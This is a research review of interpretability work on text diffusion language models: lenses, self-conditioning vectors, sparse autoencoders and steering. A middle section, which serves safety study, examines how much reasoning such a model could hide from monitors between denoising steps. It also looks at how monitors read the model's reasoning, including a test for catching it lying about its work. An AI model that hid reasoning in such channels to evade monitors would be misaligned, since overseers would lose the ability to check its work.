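The "conditioned" lens applies this whole stage to earlier layers, while the "raw" lens applies only $W_U$.

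Dream needs a different adjustment. It was adapted from an ordinary language model and still predicts the next token, so the stream at position 6 produces the word for position 7. A lens that ignored this shift would compare each reading with the wrong word.

| Model | Texts | Steps | Depths decoded | Best agreement, raw lens | Best agreement, either lens | How agreement rises with depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
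| MDLM | 200 | 128 | 13 | 8% | 87% | Gradually |
| SEDD | 200 | 256 | 13 | 72% | 86% | Gradually |
| Dream | 100 | 64 | 15 | 93% | 93% | Sharply, at layer 22 of 28 |
| LLaDA | 64 | 64 | 17 | 100% | 100% | Sharply, at layer 26 of 32 |

In MDLM, the raw lens, which skips part of the output stage, reaches only 8%, compared with 87% for the full output stage. Zhou and colleagues attribute this gap to the noise level and conclude that the stream is essentially unreadable without it. But their equation for the raw lens also leaves out the normalisation, so the two lenses may differ in more than the noise level. Giving the full output stage a deliberately wrong noise level would separate the two causes. SEDD has the same architecture and reaches 72% with the raw lens, so the architecture alone doesn't make the noise level necessary.

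### Gradual in small models, sharp in large ones

With the conditioned lens, agreement in MDLM rises along both axes:

| Block of MDLM | Step 0 | Step 64 | Step 127 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 11.3% | 20.9% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 37.9% | 54.9% |
| 8 | 3.8% | 53.3% | 77.4% |
| 11 (last) | 3.6% | 60.1% | 86.9% |

At the last step, every group of blocks increases agreement. At step 0, agreement stays under 4% at every block, and the last six blocks don't increase it. Every position is still masked at that point and MDLM draws its tokens at random, so most of the text hasn't been decided yet and no layer could contain it. The lack of increase therefore doesn't mean that the last six blocks are idle.

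In Dream and LLaDA, the logit lens recovers little of the final text until a late layer, where agreement with that text jumps. Earlier layers may still contribute to predictions, because a layer can do necessary work in a form that the output matrix can't decode. Zhou and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that only the layers from the jump onwards contribute. In their own experiments, a simple classifier could tell positive from negative film reviews with 95.5% accuracy from LLaDA's layer 14, twelve layers before the jump, even with half the words masked.

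Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*. They ran LLaDA on ten school maths problems, and it normally solved seven. It solved three when they removed layers 15 to 18, all well before the boundary, and none when they removed layers 1 to 4. Ten problems is a tiny sample, but drops this large are hard to reconcile with the idea that only the last few layers matter.

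Zhong and colleagues also applied the lens to LLaDA, including the final normalisation and excluding the mask placeholder from the possible answers. They too found that early layers predict almost nothing directly and late layers predict well. The stream itself changes much more smoothly than the readings do. Its cosine similarity from one layer to the next averaged 0.93, with no sudden break in the middle or late layers. That is still a turn of about 22 degrees per layer, so the stream could change considerably across layers. But the smoothness suggests that the sharp boundary in the readings may mark where the stream's format begins to fit the output matrix, rather than where the model settles on an answer.

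The contrast between small and large models is also based on only two of each. The two groups differ in training as well as size, and Zhou and colleagues read the small models with the conditioned lens and the large ones with the raw lens. The location of the boundary is approximate too, because they took readings at 17 depths in a 32-layer model, or about one for every two layers.

### What agreement with the final text measures

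Late in denoising, most of the words are already visible. If three quarters of the positions are visible, and the lens decodes every visible word correctly but only 40% of the masked ones, agreement is 85%, and 75 of those points come from recognising words in the input. The rise from left to right in MDLM's table could come largely from this effect, so the masked positions need a separate score.

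Zhou and colleagues report a logit lens result for MDLM. At masked positions, agreement in the last block rises from 3.6% at the first step to 53.1% at the last. They interpret this as the model increasingly planning words it has not yet written. That is possible, but agreement could also rise because a gap is easier to fill when nearly all the words around it are visible.

At the last block, the conditioned lens gives the model's actual prediction, and at the last step the sampler should fill the remaining gaps from that prediction. If so, the 53.1% measures how often the random draw picked the model's first choice. A perfect lens on an earlier layer could hardly do better, so the fair comparison for any layer is the last layer at the same step, not 100%.

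Results at visible positions are also hard to interpret. According to Zhou and colleagues, the lens recovers over 80% of MDLM's visible words from block 5 onwards. That doesn't fit the 54.9% for block 5 at the last step, when almost every word should be visible, so the 80% probably describes earlier steps. In Dream, agreement at visible positions peaks at 97.6% halfway through and then falls to 66.4% at the last step. Zhou and colleagues think this happens because nearly finished texts are unlike what the model saw in training. A simpler explanation may be that nothing keeps predictions at visible positions accurate, since the sampler ignores them and the training loss for masked diffusion normally covers only masked positions.

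He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, avoid most of these problems by comparing each layer with the model's own prediction at the same step. They took 2,000 worked arithmetic solutions, masked the digits of the final answer along with some earlier digits, and ran LLaDA and Dream once on each masked version. For every answer digit, they counted how many consecutive layers, counting back from the last, had the same top token, and they called this count persistence. Because the right answers were known, they could also check whether persistence was related to correctness.

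The logit lens provides information about Dream's errors that the model's final confidence misses, though the evidence is only correlational. Among predictions with a final confidence between 0.6 and 0.7, 26.5% were wrong when the token had persisted for at least two layers, but only 4.6% when it had persisted for at least ten. Above a confidence of 0.95, persistence made no difference because nearly all of the predictions were right. For tokens that had persisted for five to eight layers, the error rate rose from 4.6% to 23.7% as the drop in probability before the last layer grew.

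The boundary at layer 22 is also less sharp once persistence is considered. A persistence of ten layers in Dream reaches back to layer 19, so at least some digits were readable before layer 22. The test may be an easy case, because most of the working was visible.

### The lens that didn't work on DiffusionGemma

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* reports difficulty getting the logit lens to work well on the model's intermediate layers and lists the reason as an open question. It reports more success with the predictions that the model passes from one step to the next. Several explanations are possible, and each suggests a test.

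The simplest explanation for the logit lens failing on DiffusionGemma is that the format of the activations changes between layers, as it does in some ordinary language models. DiffusionGemma is a fine-tuned version of Gemma 4, so the first test is to apply the same lens to Gemma 4. If the lens fails there too, diffusion isn't the cause.

DiffusionGemma's canvas holds random words instead of masks, which could also distort what the lens shows. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* describes how the model has to work out which words are noise. An early layer may still carry the random word, and the lens would then show it. Averaging the stream over several random fillings of the same position should remove that word and leave what the model has inferred from the context.

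A third possibility is that the lens might pick up the previous step's guess from the self-conditioning vectors rather than what the current step has computed. These vectors are zero at the first step, so if the lens worked better there, that would suggest they are the cause. Finally, the model sometimes determines a word before it determines the word's position. A lens scored position by position would count a correct word as wrong if it appeared one place too early.

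A follow-up post on the AI Alignment Forum, *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning*, makes format drift look more likely, though it used a different lens. The Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced, measures how a small change at layer $\ell$ alters the last layer, averages this over many texts, and uses the resulting matrix to translate the stream before decoding it:

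$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The post fitted one such lens to Gemma 4 and two to DiffusionGemma, one with causal attention and one with bidirectional, and tried each lens on both models. It scored the lenses by how often an expected intermediate concept, such as a planned rhyme, appeared among the top 20 tokens. The lenses largely transferred between the models, even though their activations grew less alike with depth. So DiffusionGemma's middle layers contain readable words once a linear map has corrected the format. However, the test tasks came from work on ordinary language models, and success on them doesn't show that the lenses work on a canvas that is still mostly noise.

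### What should a tuned lens match?

A tuned lens is the other obvious remedy, and the DiffusionGemma researchers suggest trying one. Nobody appears to have published a tuned lens for a text diffusion model. Whoever trains the first one will have to choose a target, because "the model's output" could mean the network's prediction at this step, $p_t$, or the token that ends up in the finished text, $x_{\text{final}}$. If $q_{\ell,t}$ is the lens's distribution for one masked position, the two possible losses are

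$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_t \,\|\, q_{\ell,t}\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{final}} = -\log q_{\ell,t}(x_{\text{final}}).$$

The choice of loss hardly matters in an ideal case. Suppose the network gives a masked position a 60% chance of "Monday" and a 40% chance of "Tuesday", and these probabilities are exactly right. If the sampler draws one token at a time, "Monday" will appear in 60% of the finished texts, whatever other words come first. The same lens is then best under both losses, though the final text is a noisier training target.

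Real samplers often take the most probable token instead of drawing at random, and then the targets differ. Suppose the network gives "Monday" the highest probability at step 5, but a word it writes at step 30 always changes the choice to "Tuesday". Training a lens on the final text would reward it for predicting "Tuesday" at step 5, before the network has computed that answer. A linear correction can't simulate 25 steps of denoising, but it can learn shortcuts, such as which words the sampler tends to end up with. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) raises a similar concern about ordinary models. Its tuned lenses were trained to match the true probabilities of an artificial random process instead of the model's output, and the paper notes that such a lens may reveal mechanisms the model doesn't use.

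The current step's prediction is therefore the better target for finding out what the network has computed so far. The final text is suited to forecasting the outcome from a partial run, but a forecast from layer 10 means little unless it is more accurate than the last layer's prediction at the same step.

The lens should probably be trained only on masked positions, because at visible ones it would learn to imitate predictions that nobody uses. *LatentLens* (2026) tested a similar case in models that process images alongside text. It trained tuned lenses on the positions that hold pieces of an image, where a language model's next-word prediction has no obvious meaning. Compared with the plain logit lens, the share of interpretable readings rose by 1.8 percentage points in one model and fell in the other three.

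The correction also has to work at different noise levels. Using a separate correction for each of MDLM's 12 blocks at each of its 128 steps would require about 900 million parameters, seven times as many as the model itself. One correction per block, trained on all noise levels and adjusted for the current one, as MDLM's output stage is, would require far fewer.

Wang and Reid point out that the Jacobian lens comes from the model's own linear behaviour, not from training a decoder, so it needs no target. It still needs an endpoint, which in a masked model must be the last layer of the same step because gradients don't pass through the sampler. Either lens could test what causes the sharp boundary at layer 26 in LLaDA. If a linear correction made layers 15 to 25 readable, the jump would be mostly a change of format.

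## Can people read what a text diffusion model carries from one step to the next?

The logit lens worked poorly on DiffusionGemma's intermediate layers, but someone monitoring the model may not need to read those layers. If everything that passes between steps is readable, only the computation within a single step is hidden. That is about as much as is hidden in an ordinary language model, where the computation behind each token can't be read. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* therefore focuses on the state between steps.

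### What passes between steps

At each of its 256 canvas positions, DiffusionGemma carries a token and a self-conditioning vector. The token is one of 262,144 vocabulary entries, so it holds at most 18 bits. The vector has 2,816 numbers, the model's hidden size according to *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026). It can hold far more information than the token, but nobody can read it by eye.

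Both come from the same prediction. The sampler divides the network's logits by a temperature, which falls from 0.8 to 0.4 over the 48 possible steps and so sharpens the probabilities more and more. These probabilities are the weights in the average of token embeddings that forms the vector. If a position has a 70% chance of "Monday" and a 30% chance of "Tuesday", its vector is

$$s = 0.7\,E[\text{Monday}] + 0.3\,E[\text{Tuesday}].$$

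Once the feedforward network has transformed this vector, the model adds it to the embedding of the token on the canvas.

To choose the canvas tokens, the sampler draws a candidate for every position and ranks the positions by entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one token has all the probability. It starts with the most certain position and keeps accepting candidates as long as the entropies of those already accepted add up to no more than 0.1. Suppose the five lowest entropies are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.9. The first three add up to 0.09, so the sampler also accepts the fourth candidate. The total is then 0.29, so it rejects the fifth and gives that position a new random token.

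The sampler repeats the whole selection at every step, so it can replace a token it accepted earlier with a random one. The vector still carries the model's guess after the replacement. Generation ends when the average entropy is at most 0.005 and the top predictions match those of the previous step, or after 48 steps.

### How much computation could stay hidden?

Opaque serial depth, a measure from earlier work by Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, describes how long a chain of hidden computation an architecture allows, whether or not the model uses it. The measure treats the model and its sampling procedure as a circuit of simple operations, in which a person can interpret the values at some points. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the circuit that avoids all of those points.

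For Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary language model from which Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma, a software tool puts the depth at no more than 21,235. If the state between denoising steps is unreadable, the longest path in DiffusionGemma runs through all 48 steps, and the figure is 608,016. If the state is readable, the path ends after one step, and the figure is 23,571:

$$\frac{608{,}016}{21{,}235} \approx 28.6, \qquad \frac{23{,}571}{21{,}235} \approx 1.1.$$

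The first ratio is a worst case, because the model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps. The two DiffusionGemma figures imply that each extra step adds about 12,400 operations to the path. At 12 to 16 steps, the unreadable version would be roughly 8 to 10 times as deep as Gemma 4, which still leaves a lot of room for hidden reasoning.

These figures are all upper bounds, and the tool inflates them for this kind of model because it counts the sorting that sends tokens to different parts of the network and then puts them back in order. That sorting saves time but adds nothing to the reasoning. Gemma 4 31B is larger but doesn't route tokens this way, so the tool gives it a depth of only 13,750. The ratios are rough, but whether 1.1 or 28.6 applies depends almost entirely on whether people can read the vectors.

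### Removing most of what the vectors carry

Each vector is a mixture of token embeddings. The model computes the proportions along the way, so in principle the researchers could print them all. But a list of 262,144 probabilities could hide information in its long tail, so they tested how much of the list the model needs.

The researchers kept the most probable tokens at their original probabilities and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, which erases the differences among the less probable tokens. If the kept tokens have 95% between them, every other token gets about 0.00002%. They did this at every position and every step while testing the model on coding problems, competition maths and graduate-level science questions. Keeping the top eight tokens was enough to match the unmodified model, and so was keeping only tokens with a probability of at least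 0.03. That second rule keeps at most 33 tokens, and none where the model is very unsure.

Stricter limits lowered the scores. The follow-up post *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning* attributes most of this loss to the sampler, since the restricted model often got stuck repeating one token and never reached an answer. The post used a gentler sampler, with up to 96 steps, higher temperatures and an entropy budget of 0.02 instead of 0.1, and the model then performed well even when its vectors carried only the top token. This result is stronger than the original, but the gentler sampler also takes more steps and accepts fewer tokens at a time. The extra steps could make up for information that the vectors normally supply.

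The model also had plenty of space to write on the benchmarks. In Google DeepMind's measurements, DiffusionGemma produces about 7,500 tokens per problem on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench when it reasons before answering. That fills about 29 canvases, and the model carries only finished text from one canvas to the next. It would have to rely more on the vectors for a problem it must solve within one canvas. Sudoku is a good candidate, because a grid has only 81 digits and the cells constrain one another in every direction. The released model solves no Sudoku puzzles, but a version that Google DeepMind fine-tuned solves 84% of them in about 11 steps. Restricting that version's vectors would show whether it needs the probabilities of several digits at once.

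### Are the remaining tokens readable?

A short list of tokens is only useful if the tokens make sense. To test this, the researchers generated responses to 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and let every canvas run for the full 48 steps. At each step, they compared the tokens that passed the filter with the finished text. A token counted as explained if it matched the final token at its own position or at any position up to ten places away. It also counted if it was among the 50 tokens closest in meaning to one of those final tokens, as measured by embeddings.

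With the 0.03 cutoff, more than 85% of the tokens were explained even at the first steps, so the vectors mostly carry predictions about which words will appear at or near their positions.

The top-eight filter left many more tokens unexplained, especially late in denoising, when the model is nearly certain of most words. The filter always keeps eight tokens, even when the top one has a probability of 99.9%. The other seven then share at most 0.1%, and which seven they are is largely arbitrary. The researchers say they can't rule out hidden reasoning in these low-probability tokens. But the 0.03 cutoff discards them, and the benchmark scores held up without them, so they are unlikely to matter much on those tasks.

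The matching rule is generous, but it still accepts at most 21 × 51 = 1,071 different tokens at each position, or 0.4% of the vocabulary. Common tokens such as "the" or a comma would often match something nearby by chance, so comparing each list with the finished text of a different response would be a useful baseline.

Resemblance to the final text is also an imperfect measure of readability. In a summary of the work, *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues point out that the unexplained tokens may be readable. They could belong to another phrasing of the sentence, or to an intermediate result that the model later removes.

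### Watching answers form

The researchers also followed single responses step by step, which showed that the model settles roughly how much to write before it settles the words. Asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, the model predicted padding, the filler after the end of a response, with near certainty beyond position 55 after one step. The finished answer had 50 tokens. The researchers also calculated an expected length by adding up the probability that each position is not padding. It closely tracked the final length as they asked for more or fewer sentences.

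In another test, the model had to say how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, giving its answer before its reasoning. At step 4, its top prediction for the answer was 9. Over the next three steps it filled in the reasoning, and the answer changed to 8 with much higher confidence. (There are eight squares from 441 to 784, or nine if 400 counts, so the first guess may have been a different reading of the question.) Google DeepMind's technical report has a clearer example, a sum whose answer is −25. Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the sum and then had to append a correction. DiffusionGemma also started with −1, but changed it to −15 at the next step and then to −25 before anyone saw the text.

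But sometimes the model settles on an answer and the words around it before the reasoning is complete, and then fails to correct them. This is common when a different answer would have a different number of tokens, since everything after it would have to move.

The square-number example also contains what the researchers call sequence smearing. At step 3, the model gave probability to both a one-digit answer and a two-digit answer, most likely 12. The rest of the sentence starts one place later if the answer has two digits, so each position held a mixture of two words, one from each version. Reading the top token at each position could combine words from both. A simpler form, token smearing, involves a single word. When the model wrote a function to check for balanced brackets, the word "bracket" had some probability across a long stretch of the function's description before the model settled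 on a position for it. Smearing didn't occur in a sequence where each number depended on the one before, because the model couldn't predict far enough ahead.

A person reading only the finished text could work out most of what happened in these examples, but in one case study the finished text doesn't show an intermediate step. The model had to continue a sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, as in the Fibonacci numbers, and replace any units digit of 3 with "Gold". In the sequence 5, 8, 13, 21, for example, it would write 13 as "1Gold" but still add 8 and 13 to get 21. In the successful runs, DiffusionGemma often wrote the 3 first, completed the later terms, and only then replaced the 3 with "Gold". In other runs, "Gold" never ranked higher than second or third among the candidate tokens.

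The researchers describe the 3 as necessary for the later terms. The order of events supports this, but they didn't remove the 3 to see whether those terms went wrong. Preventing the model from ever predicting a 3 at that position would test this directly.

### When the second choice matters

The behavior in most of these case studies is visible in the top predictions. The follow-up post looked for cases where less likely tokens affect the outcome, and found two.

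In the first experiment, the model picks a letter and then writes the letter three places later in the alphabet. It usually chose G and J. The experimenters paused the run and added some probability to H in the vector at the first letter's position, while keeping G the most likely. In one example, the answer changed at the next step from J to K, which is three places after H. When they added several letters at once, the probabilities of all the corresponding answers rose together more often than chance would predict. So the model can apply the same shift to several candidates in parallel. It didn't do this when the task was to multiply the letter's position or take an absolute value.

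Those experiments show what the model does with probabilities that someone else has inserted, but in the second case the model produced the probabilities itself. When asked for a palindrome made of whole words, it first settled on "All leaves fall when leaves fall all". Meanwhile, the probability of "All for one and one for all" rose from almost zero over several steps, until that phrase replaced the first. When the experimenters removed the second phrase's probability from the vectors early enough, the switch didn't happen.

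*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* found competing sequences that differed only in spacing, but no convincing example of two with different meanings. The palindrome appears to be such an example. A monitor reading only the top tokens would have missed the phrase that was about to replace them, so the top tokens aren't always enough. Still, the vectors held two readable phrases and nothing more obscure.

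### Readable states and unknown algorithms

Engels and colleagues distinguish variable transparency, which means that people can understand snapshots of the model's state, from algorithmic transparency, which means that they can use those snapshots to reconstruct how the model reached its output. DiffusionGemma does well on variable transparency, but the researchers consider it less algorithmically transparent than an ordinary language model.

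An ordinary language model writes its tokens in order, so each token can depend only on the ones before it. In DiffusionGemma, all 256 predictions can change at every step, and each can depend on the whole canvas. When the answer changes from 9 to 8 while the list of squares fills in, we can't tell from the snapshots whether the list corrected the answer or the model counted the squares inside the network and adjusted both the list and the answer.

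The order in which the model settles its tokens narrows the possibilities somewhat. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, recorded when the sampler first accepted each token in 600 generations, covering six kinds of task. They measured how well this order matched the order on the page with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for strict left-to-right writing and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. For maths, code, factual questions and open-ended requests, tau was between 0.43 and 0.60. For JSON, a rigid data format whose brackets and labels the model can predict in advance, it was −0.04. (Including the padding gave a score of about −0.9, because the sampler accepts the padding at the end first, which fits the early length predictions.)

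This record is coarse. On the maths, code and open-ended tasks, the sampler accepted 13 to 26 tokens at a time, and the order within each batch is unknown. The sampler also dropped some tokens after accepting them. Asaria and colleagues counted 4,524 such cases, in 380 of the 600 generations. A word can also be the model's top prediction for several steps before the sampler accepts it, so the record doesn't show when the model first predicted it.

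An intervention gives better evidence of whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. The follow-up post describes replacing part of the reasoning with random tokens at every step and counting how often the answer changed. On harder problems, the answer changed more often and settled later. When the answer depended on the reasoning, the model stayed uncertain about the answer until the reasoning had settled. Otherwise, the model settled the answer first and filled in the explanation afterwards. In both cases, the finished response has the reasoning before the answer.

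Masked diffusion models do this too. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) found that in 74% of its responses to competition maths problems, LLaDA fixed its answer before most of its reasoning when the canvas had 512 positions. They also tested whether the order affects accuracy, using multiple-choice questions with a reserved place for the answer. Keeping that place empty until about halfway through generation raised LLaDA's accuracy from 86.7% to 90.0%, and Dream's from 55.3% to 69.7%. Delaying one word of the reasoning by the same amount helped much less. An early answer may do less harm in DiffusionGemma, which can revise tokens it has written, unlike LLaDA and Dream.

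Google DeepMind's technical report cites the transparency study and Asaria and colleagues' work as evidence that DiffusionGemma preserves its "algorithmic transparency", but neither supports that claim. The transparency study reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, and Asaria and colleagues measured the order of acceptance without testing what caused it.

### Does the finished text still reveal enough?

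For many purposes, a monitor needs to understand only enough of the algorithm to notice that something has gone wrong. The researchers compared DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 on a published set of monitorability tests. In these tests, a second model acts as the monitor, reading the first model's reasoning and answer and trying to infer something about how it reached that answer. In one type of test, the question comes with a hint, and the monitor has to work out whether the hint affected the answer. In another, every solution needs a known theorem, and the monitor has to find evidence that the model used one.

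The two models scored about the same. DiffusionGemma's reasoning was shorter on every test, which would be expected to make it harder to monitor, so it may do better at equal length. But only six of the twelve datasets allowed a comparison. On five others, at least one model didn't respond enough to the change in the question. DiffusionGemma never lied on the last one, which was the only test of whether a monitor can catch a model lying about its work.

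The responses also ran over many canvases, and DiffusionGemma reasons from one canvas to the next in finished text, as Gemma 4 does. Reasoning that fits in one canvas could be harder to monitor, and larger canvases would make such reasoning more common. A monitor could also read the intermediate predictions, but even with only the top token at each position, 12 steps produce 3,072 tokens to read for every 256 that the model writes.

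Other models may be harder to read than DiffusionGemma, which builds its vectors from token embeddings and so pushes them towards readable content. *On the Design Space of Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a similar signal as lying in the convex hull of the embeddings, meaning that it is always a weighted average of them. A model that passed on its raw activations would not have this constraint. In *Loopholing All the Way* (2026), the network receives only the self-conditioning state after the first step, and no tokens, so a monitor would have to rely entirely on that state.

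Training also affects how easy the vectors are to read. The last stage of DiffusionGemma's training lowered the entropy of the model's predictions so that it could accept more tokens per step. A low-entropy prediction puts nearly all its probability on one token, which makes the vectors easier to read. Some of the readability may therefore be a side effect of training for speed, and repeating the ablation on the model from before that stage would show how much. The researchers also warn that heavy reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers however the model reaches them, could make the vectors harder to read.

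## Do sparse autoencoders work on text diffusion models?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn separate features for topic and tone, which a lens shows poorly because they belong to a whole passage rather than a single word. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Dream and LLaDA to test whether the method works on text diffusion models. Zhou and colleagues, who built the Diffusion Logit Lens, also trained SAEs on MDLM and SEDD and used them to find out when a text's topic, sentiment and style form.

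### Masked and visible positions

A partly masked text has two kinds of position. At a visible position, the activation starts from a known word. At a masked one, it starts from the same placeholder as every other masked position, and anything specific has to arrive through attention. Wang and colleagues trained separate SAEs for the two kinds. For each training text $x_0$, they drew a mask rate $t$ between 0 and 1, masked each word with that probability to get $x_t$, and ran the model once. The SAE then minimises

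$$\mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,t,\,x_t}\left[\frac{1}{|S(x_t)|}\sum_{i \in S(x_t)} \lVert h_i - \hat h_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z_i \rVert_1\right],$$

where $h_i$ is the activation at position $i$, $\hat h_i$ its reconstruction, $z_i$ its feature coefficients, and $S(x_t)$ either the masked or the visible positions. (The SAEs they trained limit the number of active features directly.) Dividing by $|S(x_t)|$ gives every text the same weight. If every position counted equally instead, the masked-position SAE would see mostly heavily masked texts, since the average masked position comes from a text that is two-thirds masked.

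They trained 36 SAEs per model, one for each combination of six layers and six limits on active features. Each SAE had about 16,000 features and was trained on 150 million tokens of text. For comparison, they did the same for two ordinary language models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the latter a close relative of the model from which Dream was adapted.

Reconstruction improved steadily as more features were allowed, and deep layers needed more features than shallow ones to reach the same accuracy. But the score overstates reconstruction quality because it divides the squared error by the activation's squared length rather than its variance. An SAE that always returned the average activation would therefore get some credit. This could matter most for masked positions in early layers, where the activations have passed through few layers that could make them differ.

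GPT-4o-mini wrote a one-sentence description of each feature based on the passages that activated it most strongly, then used the description to predict which of a new set of passages would activate the feature. In the paper's four examples, accuracy ranged from 29% for a feature for the letter "e" to 100% for one for the letter pair "ht". A feature for single-letter variables in mathematical notation scored 71%, or 10 passages out of 14. Only four of those 14 passages activated it, so answering "none" every time would have scored the same. The accuracies are hard to interpret without that baseline.

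Zhou and colleagues named features by applying the model's output matrix to each feature's direction and listing the words that direction promotes. The results were again mixed. MDLM's strongest sports feature promotes "midfield" and "winger", but its third strongest promotes "Sorceress" and word fragments such as "anooga".

### When a rougher copy lowers the loss

An SAE's reconstruction can also replace the original activation while the model runs. In an ordinary language model, this nearly always makes predictions worse because the reconstruction loses some information. But Wang and colleagues found that doing this in the early layers of Dream and LLaDA could lower the models' loss on masked words when the SAE had only a few active features.

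Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's copy lowered the loss. This may be useful, but it isn't evidence that the SAE describes the model faithfully, although it has been counted in the SAEs' favour. A perfect copy would leave the loss unchanged, and the improvement shrank towards zero as more features were allowed, so it comes from the SAE's errors.

They don't explain the effect. A very sparse SAE may work as a filter. If early activations at masked positions contain little information, much of what the SAE discards could be noise that later layers would otherwise amplify. The SAE may also pull unusual inputs towards typical ones. Dream seems to handle almost complete texts badly, and an SAE trained on every mask rate might move their activations closer to ones the model handles well. Improvement on these texts would affect the loss substantially because it multiplies each masked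 word's error by $1/t$, where $t$ is the fraction of words masked. The few missing words in an almost complete text therefore count as much in total as the hundreds missing from an almost empty one.

A third possibility is that the SAE adapts the model to the SAE's training text. But the SAEs for Qwen and LLaMA were trained on the same text and showed the effect weakly or not at all. Measuring the change in loss separately at each mask rate would help explain the effect, as would replacing early masked activations with their average. If using the average lowers the loss just as much, the SAE's features are not responsible for the drop.

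### Steering at every step

A diffusion model processes every position at every step, so anyone steering it has to choose the positions at which to add the feature's direction:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha\, m\, s_i\, v.$$

Here $v$ is the feature's direction, $\alpha$ is the strength, $m$ is a scale for the sample, and $s_i$ is 1 at the positions to steer and 0 elsewhere. Wang and colleagues steered all positions in Dream but only the masked ones in LLaDA. A visible word can no longer change, so steering its position can affect the text only through attention from positions that are still masked. Because each model had a different setting, the main results don't show which is better.

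Each test generated 30 tokens in 30 steps from neutral openings such as "Once upon a time". The score added the gain in how strongly the text expressed the feature's concept to 0.3 times the relative fall in perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a language model finds the text. With 80 active features per SAE, the scores for Dream and its relative were:

| Layer | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream, visible-position SAE | Dream, masked-position SAE |
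|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 27 (last) | −0.02 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

At layer 26, the two LLaDA SAEs scored 0.20 and 0.17, against 0.04 for LLaMA. *DLM-Scope* concludes that steering often works better in diffusion models than in ordinary ones. But in the first five rows of the table, the concept gains alone were similar, at 0.16 to 0.28 for Qwen and 0.13 to 0.35 for Dream. Most of Dream's lead in those rows comes from a smaller rise in perplexity, and steered text can have low perplexity because it repeats itself, as LLaDA's does in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. Dream's concept gain was far larger than Qwen's only at the last layer, at about 0.3 compared with 0.03.

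More steps don't necessarily mean a stronger effect, even though the researcher intervenes at each one. In one example, a feature for upper and lower bounds made Dream write "upper" and "lower" repeatedly when it generated the text in 10 steps. With 50 steps and the same strength, the text mentioned an upper limit only once.

### Three decoding orders and one round of fine-tuning

SAE features can also show how a position changes as the text around it fills in. Wang and colleagues ran Dream on 800 school maths problems, writing one token per step in three different orders. Dream solved 8% of the problems when it filled positions in random order, 59% when it filled the position with the lowest entropy at each step, and 56% when it filled the one with the widest gap between the top two candidates.

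At each step, the paper measured how much a position's strongest features overlapped with those from the previous step. When positions were filled in random order, the features changed little between steps. In the two confidence-based orders, they changed more at first and then settled, but in deep layers they kept changing after the position had received its word. In an ordinary language model, causal attention would prevent a position's features from changing after its word was set. The strongest feature was mostly stable in all three orders, so the changes were mainly among lower-ranked features.

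Wang and colleagues suggest that these patterns could indicate how well a decoding order will perform. Three orders are too few to establish that, and two of them are very similar. It would be more informative to hold the order fixed and check whether the features behave differently on problems Dream gets right than on those it gets wrong.

When masked-position SAEs trained on the base version of Dream were inserted into the version fine-tuned to follow instructions, they affected the loss almost exactly as much as SAEs trained on the fine-tuned model itself from layer 1 to layer 23. At layer 27 they increased the loss much more, especially on the model's own responses to instructions. The results for the earlier layers may make it unnecessary to train new SAEs there, but they show only that the old SAEs still reconstruct the activations well enough. A feature could keep its direction while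 the fine-tuned model uses it differently.

### Topic early, sentiment later

Zhou and colleagues studied when particular attributes appear. They trained one SAE per layer on activations from all mask rates, with 32 features active at a time. To find the features for an attribute, they compared two sets of real texts, such as 5,000 sports stories and 5,000 business stories, with 30%, 50% or 70% of the words masked. They ranked features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two groups' average activations divided by the typical spread within each group.

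They then generated 5,000 texts with each model, kept the ones that a classifier confidently assigned to the attribute, and tracked the average activation of that attribute's top 20 features at every step. In the deepest layer they studied in MDLM, topic features reached half of their total growth at step 22 of 1,024 (2%), and sentiment features did so at step 232 (23%).

This order isn't universal. In LLaDA's deepest SAE layer, 72% of the growth in sentiment features came in the first eighth of the steps, compared with 27% to 35% for topic and style. In Dream, nothing grew until the last quarter. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this pattern comes from the ordinary language model Dream was initialized from.

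The reported settings for Dream suggest a more mundane explanation. Dream had 256 steps to write 64 tokens, so a quarter of a token was due at the first step. If the sampler rounds that down to a whole number, it writes nothing until the last quarter of the run, when 64 steps remain, and then writes one token per step. Dream doesn't receive the noise level as an input, so its activations would stay the same while nothing was written, which fits the reported growth of zero in the first six of eight blocks. Running Dream for 64 steps instead would test this explanation.

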